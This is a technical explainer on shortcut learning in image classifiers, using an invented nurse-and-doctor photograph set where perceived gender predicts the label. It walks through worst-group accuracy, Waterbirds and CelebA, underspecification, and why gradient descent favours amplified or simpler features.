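# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: gender shortcuts in nurse and doctor labels, and the effect of model complexity

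## What a spurious correlation is, and how a classifier comes to use one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". To build one, engineers gather pictures that people have already labelled, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. Sometimes the rule it finds relies on something other than the labelled object. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, a rule that detects grass will label nearly every cow correctly, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. Researchers call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation, and a learned rule that relies on it a shortcut.

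The mistake matters more when the pictures show people. Suppose a classifier has to tell nurses from doctors, and nearly all the nurses in its training photographs are women while nearly all the doctors are men. The classifier can learn to sort people by gender, and its test score may still look excellent.

### How a network learns from labelled images

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each label. Before training on a new task, the parameters are either random or taken from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. Either way, the probabilities are not yet useful for the new task.

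Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image, and a loss function supplies it. The common choice for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.98 costs 0.02, an even guess of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.02 costs 3.91, so confident mistakes are expensive. Standard training (the technical name is empirical risk minimisation) looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training images:

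$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss. An algorithm called gradient descent searches for parameters that make the loss small. It uses calculus to find the direction in which changing each parameter lowers the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats. Using the whole collection at every step would take too much computation, so each step usually uses a small random batch of images, as *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) explains.

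A network with enough parameters can fit its training images and still do badly on new ones, so engineers hold some labelled images back. They use a validation set for periodic checks during training and a test set, which plays no part in training, for the final score. All three sets usually come from one random split of a single collection. This is sensible, but a shortcut can go unnoticed because the same spurious correlation is likely to appear in all three.

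### Nurses, doctors and 1,000 photographs

The nurse and doctor task is based on an example in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, a method for mapping which parts of an image a classifier's decision depends on. The numbers below describe an invented training set of 1,000 photographs, half of doctors and half of nurses.

The classifier is meant to identify occupation from signs such as clothing and equipment, which are the core feature. Gender, as annotators perceive it in the image, is the spurious attribute because it is correlated with the label in the training data but should not determine the prediction. Combining the two labels with the two values of the attribute gives four groups. A conflicting image goes against the training pattern by showing a female doctor or a male nurse.

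| Group | Partial set | Complete set | Label from gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 490 | 500 | doctor (right) |
| Female doctors | 10 | 0 | nurse (wrong) |
| Male nurses | 10 | 0 | doctor (wrong) |
| Female nurses | 490 | 500 | nurse (right) |

Gender and label match in all but 20 images in the partial version, and in every image in the complete version.

A rule that ignores occupation and calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse gets 490 + 490 = 980 of the 1,000 images in the partial set right, or 98%. It gets all 1,000 images in the complete set right, but none of the 20 conflicting images.

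Average accuracy hides that last figure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ images,

$$\text{acc}_g(f) = \frac{\text{number of images in } g \text{ that } f \text{ labels correctly}}{n_g}, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\, \text{acc}_g(f).$$

On the partial set, the gender rule has an average accuracy of 98% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Suppose an occupation rule uses clothing and equipment instead, and is right 95% of the time in every group. It ranks below the gender rule on average accuracy but above it on worst-group accuracy. On the complete set, worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the gender rule's failure, because two of the four groups are empty and the rule scores 100% in the other two. Conflicting images for the test would have to come from another source.

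The same arithmetic shows why training can lead to the shortcut. Suppose a network has learned only to detect gender, and assigns a probability of 0.98 to "doctor" for men and to "nurse" for women. Its average loss on the partial set is 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.91, or about 0.098, compared with 0.69 for an even guess on every image. Gender alone therefore reduces the loss by about 86%, although the network has no information about occupation. About four fifths of the remaining loss comes from the 20 conflicting images, the only ones the gender rule gets wrong. The complete set has no conflicting images, so the network can push its probabilities towards 1 and its loss towards zero using gender alone.

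### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, including real-world ones. In a toy example, they trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to classify the objects by their location.

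A classifier could use at least three rules to tell the original stars from the moons: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on a test set from the same source, so that test cannot show which one the classifier uses. Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible rules as nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training images, and some of those also work on a test set from the same source. Only a few of these, including the intended rule, still work when the data change in a way that breaks the accidental pattern.

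The gender rule would also score about 98% on a test set of 200 images from the same source as the partial version of the nurse and doctor set, because only about four of those images would conflict with the rule.

Collecting more pictures does not fix this by itself, because a larger collection from the same source contains the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. More scans from the original hospitals would have contained the same token.

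*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives part of the reason a network settles on the shortcut when the core feature is also in the picture. Networks tend to learn whichever pattern is easier, and they lean towards the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Occupation could well be the noisier signal here, because nurses and doctors often wear the same scrubs.

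### Why "spurious" is a judgement about purpose

In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, which means it arose by chance or because some third thing drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The rest objected to a correlation for what it does in practice, and their objections fell into four kinds, with some papers raising more than one:

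- The correlation does not generalise to new data (126 papers). If half of a hospital's doctors and nine tenths of its nurses are women, the gender rule gets half the doctors and nine tenths of the nurses right, so it scores 70% on an equal mix of the two.
- It is not relevant to the task (104 papers). Gender is no part of what makes someone a nurse.
- It is harmful (80 papers). Tagging female doctors as nurses repeats a stereotype about them.
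- A human would not use it (53 papers). This is the weakest objection here, because people guessing a stranger's job may well go by gender themselves.

These reasons do not always apply together. If a classifier is used only on photographs from the original source, where the pattern holds 98% of the time, the gender rule generalises well, but someone who objects on grounds of harm will still want it removed. Bell and Wang fairly complain that researchers ask for rules that generalise without specifying to which data. A builder who writes down the objection at the start will know which test images to collect.

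The correlation between gender and label is still real, with a coefficient of 0.96 in the partial set and exactly 1 in the complete set. Under the 2024 survey's definition, whoever specifies a task decides which input features are relevant to it, and any correlation between the target and another feature is spurious, however strong it is. A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

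Whether a feature is core or a shortcut depends on the task. Suppose an archivist wanted to sort the same 1,000 photographs by perceived gender, to find out how a picture library portrays women. Hair and faces would become the core feature, and a rule based on stethoscopes would be the shortcut, even though the photographs and the correlations in them would be the same.

The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Most nurses worldwide are women, so part of the correlation between gender and job would appear in any fair sample of hospital staff. In a collection where 98% of the doctors are men, much of the imbalance comes from how the photographs were chosen.

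### What the gender labels record

Gender labels in image datasets record the impression of annotators, who look at a picture and choose one of two categories. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for measuring bias in image datasets, treats these labels as socially perceived gender expression and warns that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from an image. Having only two categories also means that non-binary people are mislabelled. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) still uses two, on the grounds that visual cues are generally inadequate for perceiving non-binary gender.

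Annotators often can't form a clear impression of a person's gender from a photograph. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had three crowd workers label the gender of each of 28,315 people in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. By majority vote, 47.4% were labelled male, 23.7% female and 26.6% "unsure". Contradictory labels were most common for children, for people whose features were obscured, and for people who did not fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. This is a problem for the nurse and doctor task because surgical masks and caps hide much of what annotators go by. Anyone sorting hospital photographs into four groups therefore needs a policy for people who fit none of them.

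Perceived gender is at least a suitable quantity for studying shortcuts, because a network also has only appearance to go on. Appearance includes more than the face. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the gender labels in COCO from altered images. They measured performance by AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The network still reached 70.8% when a rectangle covered the whole person. A simple model given only the average red, green and blue of each image reached 58.0%. A classifier that "uses gender" may therefore be using hair, pose, setting or colour, and covering the faces would not necessarily stop it.

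### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds, one of the two standard datasets for testing this problem, is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, leaving only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Because they chose the backgrounds, Sagawa and colleagues could put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set.

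CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with forty yes-or-no attributes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* for research on recognising facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues set up a version in which the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. The two were already correlated in the photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

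There is some reason to doubt the CelebA labels. Liu and colleagues credit them to "a professional labeling company", and Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, note that the documentation gives little information about who decided on the labels or how they settled ambiguous cases. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people relabel 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about "Male" on 23 images and about "Blond Hair" on 101, so hair color, which the classifier is supposed to learn, is less clear-cut than gender, which it is supposed to ignore. Wu and colleagues also estimated that about 4% of the images labeled "Male" are mislabeled. A blonde woman mislabeled this way is counted among the blond men, a group small enough for such errors to matter.

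Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on both datasets with ResNet-50, a common pretrained network. On Waterbirds, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the rare ones, so the failures appeared only on new images.

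## Checking whether the training data can separate occupation from gender

Before training a classifier, a builder can check whether the photographs contain the evidence needed to tell an occupation rule from a gender rule. The builder labels each image by occupation and perceived gender, counts the images in each of the four resulting groups, and looks at the smallest counts. In the partial set, the smallest groups are female doctors and male nurses, with 10 images each, and the complete set has no images of either.

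### Counting the groups

Most of the work in this check is labeling gender. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure worth copying. FACET is a collection of about 32,000 images for testing vision models, and its 52 categories of people include doctors and nurses. Annotators recorded whether a person had more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male ones, or attributes outside the gender binary, and they could mark "cannot be determined". They could also give one person two occupations, such as when someone in scrubs might be a doctor or a nurse. FACET's terms forbid training on its annotations, so it can be used to test a classifier but not to fill a gap in the training set.

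The count needs a column for images in which the person's gender is unclear. Annotators for *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) rarely hesitated when sorting computer-generated pictures of hospital staff by gender, even when the people wore surgical masks, but image generators tend to exaggerate gendered features. The unclear share can be large in real photographs, as in COCO, where crowd workers were unsure about the gender of roughly a quarter of the people.

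Labelling mistakes do the most damage in the small groups. If annotators get gender wrong in 2% of the images in the complete set, they will record 10 of the 500 male doctors as women and 10 of the 500 female nurses as men, and the complete set will look exactly like the partial one. Someone should therefore recheck every image in the small groups, which takes a few minutes for 20 images. Automatic labelling can introduce the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets and found that creators who use algorithms to add such labels rarely report how accurate the algorithms are.

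Percentages can hide how few images a group has. In Waterbirds, the rare 5% of each class is 184 landbirds over water but only 56 waterbirds over land, according to the counts in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026). There is no fixed threshold for how many images are enough, but as a rough guide for measurement, Gustafson and colleagues compare two groups within an occupation only if each has at least 50. The groups in the test set need to be counted too. A test set of 200 images from the same source as the partial set would contain about two female doctors, so the measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

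The images in a very small group may also share irrelevant features by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates the probability for a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and present half the time. All $n$ images of a rare class share the same value with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten images. But a photograph has many features, and among 10,000 independent ones of this kind, about 20 would match across all ten images by chance. The larger groups provide some protection. If all ten female doctors happen to stand in front of a blue wall, about half of the 490 female nurses will too, so a classifier can't tell the two groups apart by the wall alone.

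A network can also memorise each of ten images and still fail on new ones, as happened with the rare groups in Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), worst-group accuracy on new images fell below 10% in several cases. The problem was worse in datasets with two rare groups than in those with one, but the correlation was also stronger in the datasets with two.

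### What an empty group leaves open

Suppose that clothing and equipment reveal the occupation in every photograph of the complete set. The occupation rule and the gender rule then give the same answer for all 1,000 images. If they are also equally confident, they have the same loss on each image, so minimizing the average loss in standard training does not favor either rule. More photographs with the same pairing would not change this.

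Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, express the problem as a set of near-optimal functions. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions a model could learn, $p$ the distribution that the images and labels come from, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of a function $f$ on that distribution. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

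If the loss is the share of images that a function gets wrong, two members of the set can disagree on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the images, because each is wrong on at most $\varepsilon$ of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is at most 2 images in 100, however differently the two functions behave on other data. Held-out images from the same source therefore provide little basis for choosing between them. Under complete correlation they provide none, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even the set with $\varepsilon = 0$ contains classifiers that use only the spurious attribute.

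DivDis is a method that learns several possible classification rules and then uses extra images to choose among them. In the DivDis paper's version of the cow example, all the camels stand on sand, and the correct label for one picture of a cow in the desert shows whether to classify by animal or by background.

In the partial set, the gender rule is wrong on 2% of the images, so it belongs to the near-optimal set at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ but not at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where a perfect occupation rule remains. The 20 conflicting images can therefore separate the two rules, but only if the occupation rule is right more than 98% of the time, which is hard to achieve when both professions wear scrubs.

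Sometimes only one group is missing. For example, a dataset might contain 500 male doctors, no female doctors, 250 male nurses and 250 female nurses. The gender rule now misclassifies every male nurse, so training strongly penalizes it. But a mixed rule could also predict "doctor" only for a man dressed as a doctor and "nurse" for everyone else. The table gives the training accuracy of all three rules, again assuming that clothing and equipment always reveal the occupation.

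| Rule | Complete set | Only female doctors missing | Partial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gender | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| Doctor only if male and dressed as one | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The mixed rule fits the middle dataset perfectly but misclassifies every female doctor. If even one group has no training examples, the data don't determine how the classifier will label images from that group.

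A group may also be empty by chance. If 0.6% of the doctors in a picture library were women, a random draw of 500 doctors would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Drawing another 10,000 doctors would then help, because about 60 of them would be women and would conflict with the pattern. If the library never shows women as doctors, the builder has to get images from another source.

### Underspecification

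This problem is an instance of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from a structural failure, in which a model needs the spurious attribute to get the best possible score. For instance, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, in which case ignoring the ink would have lowered accuracy.

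The nurse and doctor task can fail in either way. If clothing and equipment always reveal the occupation, the complete set is underspecified because a good rule is available but the data do not favour it over others. D'Amour and colleagues trace such failures to a lack of positivity, the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination of values can occur. An empty group directly violates this requirement. If some photographs show only a person in plain scrubs, gender helps to predict the label in those images, and the failure becomes structural. Training will then favour a rule that uses gender, and removing that rule will lower the score on the original source.

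If a failure is purely structural, repeated training runs should all produce roughly the same defect, whereas underspecification lets them differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

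Another of their experiments tested the link between gender and occupation directly, but in text rather than images. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each of the 100 resulting models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' ordinary test scores all fell between 0.87 and 0.90. Test score and reliance on gender were only weakly related, so picking the model with the best score would have been a poor way to find one that relied less on gender.

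### Training on five mixes of doctors and nurses

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, ran the nurse and doctor experiment with real photographs. They mainly wanted to test whether explanation methods reveal bias, but they first measured how accuracy changes with the gender mix. They downloaded pictures of doctors and nurses from Google image search, removed stylised images and those showing both men and women, and labelled the rest by gender and skin colour. They then fine-tuned five copies of AlexNet, a 2012 image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet, using a different gender mix for each and balancing skin colour in every group.

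The first column below gives the share of training images that follow the familiar pattern of male doctors and female nurses. The rest are female doctors and male nurses. All figures are percentages.

| Images following the pattern | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses | Average of the four groups | Tested on its own mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.0 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
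| 75 | 77.8 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| 25 | 71.4 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 66.7 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 53.5 | 73.0 | 86.0 |

The model in the first row was trained on completely correlated data, in which every doctor was male and every nurse was female. It scored 79.3% when tested only on those two groups. The model trained on balanced data scored 77.8% on a test set with its own balanced mix, but 75.8% on male doctors and female nurses alone. A builder whose test set had the same pairing as the training set would therefore choose the first model. When all four groups count equally, the balanced model scores higher, at 77.8% to 69.6%.

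Even so, the first model must have learned some signs of occupation. A model that used only gender would score 0% on female doctors and male nurses, but this one averaged 59.9% on those two groups, against 50% for guessing. A general preference for answering "doctor" can't explain that, since it would raise accuracy on one group and lower it on the other. Tong and Kagal likewise conclude that the model used both clothing and gender. When gender and occupation are completely correlated in the training data, a model can fit the data with any mix of the two kinds of cue.

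With no conflicting images in training, accuracy was 19.4 points higher on the groups that followed the pattern than on the groups that broke it. When a quarter of the training images conflicted, the gap was 3.7 points. Tong and Kagal tested no proportions between these, and the invented partial set, with 2% conflicting images, falls in that range.

The exact figures may not hold for other networks or training runs. AlexNet is old, and Tong and Kagal kept its convolutional layers, which detect visual features, fixed during fine-tuning. The model could only recombine features learned from ImageNet, and a network that learned new ones might rely on gender more or less. They also trained only one model per mix, so we can't tell from the table how much the results would vary with the random seed.

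The size of the dataset is uncertain too. Tong and Kagal describe eight groups of 200 images, or 1,600 in total. Fabris and colleagues list about 500 images of health professionals but also roughly 200 per group, which is inconsistent because even four groups of 200 would make 800. The size affects how precise each accuracy in the table is. At an accuracy of around 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points with 200 test images and over 6 points with 60. With errors that large, the 57.0% for male nurses could easily be due to chance, though the broad pattern across the five rows is harder to explain that way.

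Tong and Kagal also warn that their data are balanced only for the attributes they labelled, and not for posture, background or glasses. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) measured how well a classifier could predict gender when trained on one image feature at a time, using equal numbers of women and men. On a benchmark drawn from COCO, objects alone gave 76.3% accuracy, while lighting gave 51.0%, close to chance. Having images in all four groups therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut through something else in the picture, such as a desk that appears mostly with doctors.

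A careful builder will repeat the count for every attribute that seems likely to matter. Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, because each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Two occupations and five attributes make 64 groups, and 1,000 photographs spread evenly would leave fewer than 16 in each.

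## Predicting which of two equally good rules a network will learn

When occupation and gender predict every training label equally well, a rule based on either one gives the same average loss. Training still ends with one set of parameters, which depends on the path gradient descent takes and on how strongly each feature shows up in the pixels. A model with two inputs is enough to show this effect.

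### Two inputs that are both always right

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a doctor and −1 for a nurse. Suppose each photograph in the complete set is described by two numbers, a core feature $x_1 = y$ for occupation and a spurious feature $x_2 = ky$ for gender. The positive constant $k$ is the size of the gender signal relative to the occupation signal. It does not affect how often either feature is right, since both have the correct sign on every image.

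A linear model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts "doctor" if it is positive. The score multiplied by $y$ is the margin, which measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Every training image has the same margin, $w_1 + kw_2$. The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only occupation, and $(0, 1/k)$, which use only gender, both give a margin of 1. Infinitely many mixtures of the two also give a margin of 1, and all of these weights have the same loss.

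Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which mixture gradient descent finds. If a linear model can classify every training image correctly, the weights keep growing, but their direction approaches that of the smallest weights with a margin of at least 1 on every image. "Smallest" here means the lowest sum of squares, so the problem is

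$$\min_{w_1, w_2}\; w_1^2 + w_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + kw_2 \ge 1, \qquad \text{with solution} \qquad (w_1, w_2) = \frac{(1,\,k)}{1+k^2}.$$

In this small case, each image changes a weight in proportion to the matching input, so $w_2$ always changes $k$ times as much as $w_1$. If both start at zero, $w_2$ stays $k$ times as large as $w_1$ throughout training.

A conflicting image has the inputs $(y, -ky)$, and its margin is

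$$w_1 - kw_2 = \frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}.$$

| $k$ | Weights | Share of the training margin that comes from gender | Margin on a conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 20% | +0.6 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 80% | −0.6 |

The gender and occupation signals both predict the label perfectly on the training images, but the stronger signal determines the model's output. At $k = 2$ the model labels every female doctor a nurse, while at $k = 0.5$ it labels all of them correctly.

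Soudry and colleagues stress that this bias is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, scales each weight's step separately, so in this example both weights would grow at roughly the same rate. The conflicting margin at $k = 2$ would then be about −0.33, which is less extreme but still wrong.

A model can rely on a stronger signal even when another signal is more accurate. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear model a core input that was always right, a shortcut ten times as large that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples but got fewer than 40% right on new examples in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had relied on the shortcut for most of the training examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

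### How available a feature is

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The constant $k$ is one kind of availability, which the paper calls amplification.

Repeating a feature across several inputs also amplifies it. Suppose four separate inputs carry gender and one carries occupation, all of them equal to $y$. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are then 1/5 each. An image whose gender and occupation conflict has a margin of 1/5 − 4/5 = −0.6, the same as when a single gender input is twice as strong as the occupation input.

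Hermann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They compared each trained model with the best possible classifier for the data, since some use of a correlated feature can be justified. Networks with a nonlinear layer relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did when it was sufficiently amplified, even if it was less reliable than the core feature. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers.

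Linear models were almost free of this bias, unlike in the two-input example, because both features in this experiment sometimes predict the wrong label. No weights bring the loss to zero, so there is one best finite set. If a feature is 64 times as large, its best weight is 1/64 as large, and the predictions stay the same. In the complete set, many different weights fit perfectly, so the size of the signal can affect which ones the model learns.

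Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for wide two-layer networks with ReLU activation. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance, in standard deviations, from the average of each class to the boundary between the classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. By this rule, the less reliable feature has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation assumes very little noise, so the exact threshold matters less than the trade-off between reliability and amplification.

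Size affects a feature's availability in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image, and the colour of each shape indicated the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle even if the square was the better guide to the label. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

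*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features that account for the most variance in the raw pixels, so measuring that variance gives a rough estimate, before training, of which rule a network will learn first. Its test data were handwritten digits in red or green, with the colour matching the label 90% of the time, and colour accounted for 25% of the variation between images. Perceived gender probably accounts for far less of the pixel variation in hospital photographs. However, raw pixels are a poor guide to which features a pretrained network will learn easily, because it works with features it has already learned to extract.

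### Simplicity bias

A large feature can still be hard to use if the rule connecting it to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. If high values of a feature mean "doctor" and low values mean "nurse", the rule needs one cut-off. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the scale, it needs four cut-offs.

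Researchers built datasets with one simple feature, which separates the classes at a single cut-off, and many complex features, which separate them using five bands. Any one of these features was enough to classify every example. To find out which ones a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label but keeps its values realistic. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them.

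They found the same with pictures. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy from the digit and ignored the photograph. GoogLeNet, one of the four, got 95.4% right when it had only the photographs, so they were not too hard to learn.

In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and every complex feature did so every time. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same kinds of network scored 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on new data from the same source as the training data.

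These results are more extreme than the two-input example suggests. In that example, the weaker feature always keeps some of the weight, while Shah and colleagues' networks gave the complex features essentially none. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a later study of the same digits and vehicles, treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the network as the most important features. It reports that this method finds networks that do use the photographs. It therefore seems that standard training tends to make networks ignore the harder feature, and that a different method can change this.

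Digits and cars are an artificial pairing, but Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with attributes of real faces, including gender, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They used UTKFace, a set of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and reduced each attribute to two categories. In the training images all three attributes were perfectly correlated, so any one of them would give the right answer. They then tested the network on every combination of attributes and scored its answers against each attribute separately. A network that used only gender would score 100% on gender and 50% on age and ethnicity.

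The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This order held for three quite different kinds of network and across ten runs with different starting parameters. However, none of the three attributes dominated, and together they could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images that followed the training pattern. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. When they let ethnicity vary freely, gender ranked first.

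They also tested networks on simple coloured shapes, and the networks relied far more on colour than on any other attribute. To see whether this was because colour is simpler to learn, they looked for the smallest version of one network that could learn each attribute alone with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet-20, the only network that did not rely almost exclusively on colour, favoured the other attributes in the same order.

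### Why the shortcut comes first

A network favors one rule partly because it learns that rule faster. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer network trained with small random batches. The core feature in their problem is exclusive-or (XOR): the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful without the other. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all examples.

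Training has two main phases. In the first, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially, because that single input already reduces the loss. The weights for XOR grow too, but they start well behind. In the second, the network becomes confident on the examples that fit the shortcut, and their loss falls close to zero. Those examples then have almost no effect on the parameters, so the XOR feature stops developing. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on those that conflict with it.

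The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so the data it covers is closer to the complete set than to the partial one. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed share, the network can learn XOR later in training if there are enough conflicting examples, but it still keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

They also give a simplified calculation for a single neuron. If $\lambda$ is the share of conflicting examples, the core feature grows at the rate

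$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This rate is 0.15 for the partial set, where $\lambda = 0.02$, and 0.40 for a set with 10% conflicting images. The core feature would therefore take two to three times as long to overtake the shortcut in the partial set as in the 10% set. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, so does the rate, and in that limit the core feature never overtakes the shortcut.

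The 20 conflicting images have little effect in the first steps of training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) shows that each feature's early contribution is proportional to its squared strength times a count of images. For the core feature of doctors, the count is all 500 doctors, and for maleness it is the number of male doctors minus the number of male nurses, or 490 − 10 = 480. Gender therefore contributes more from the start if its squared strength is more than 500/480 (about 1.04) times occupation's. In the complete set, the threshold would be exactly 1.

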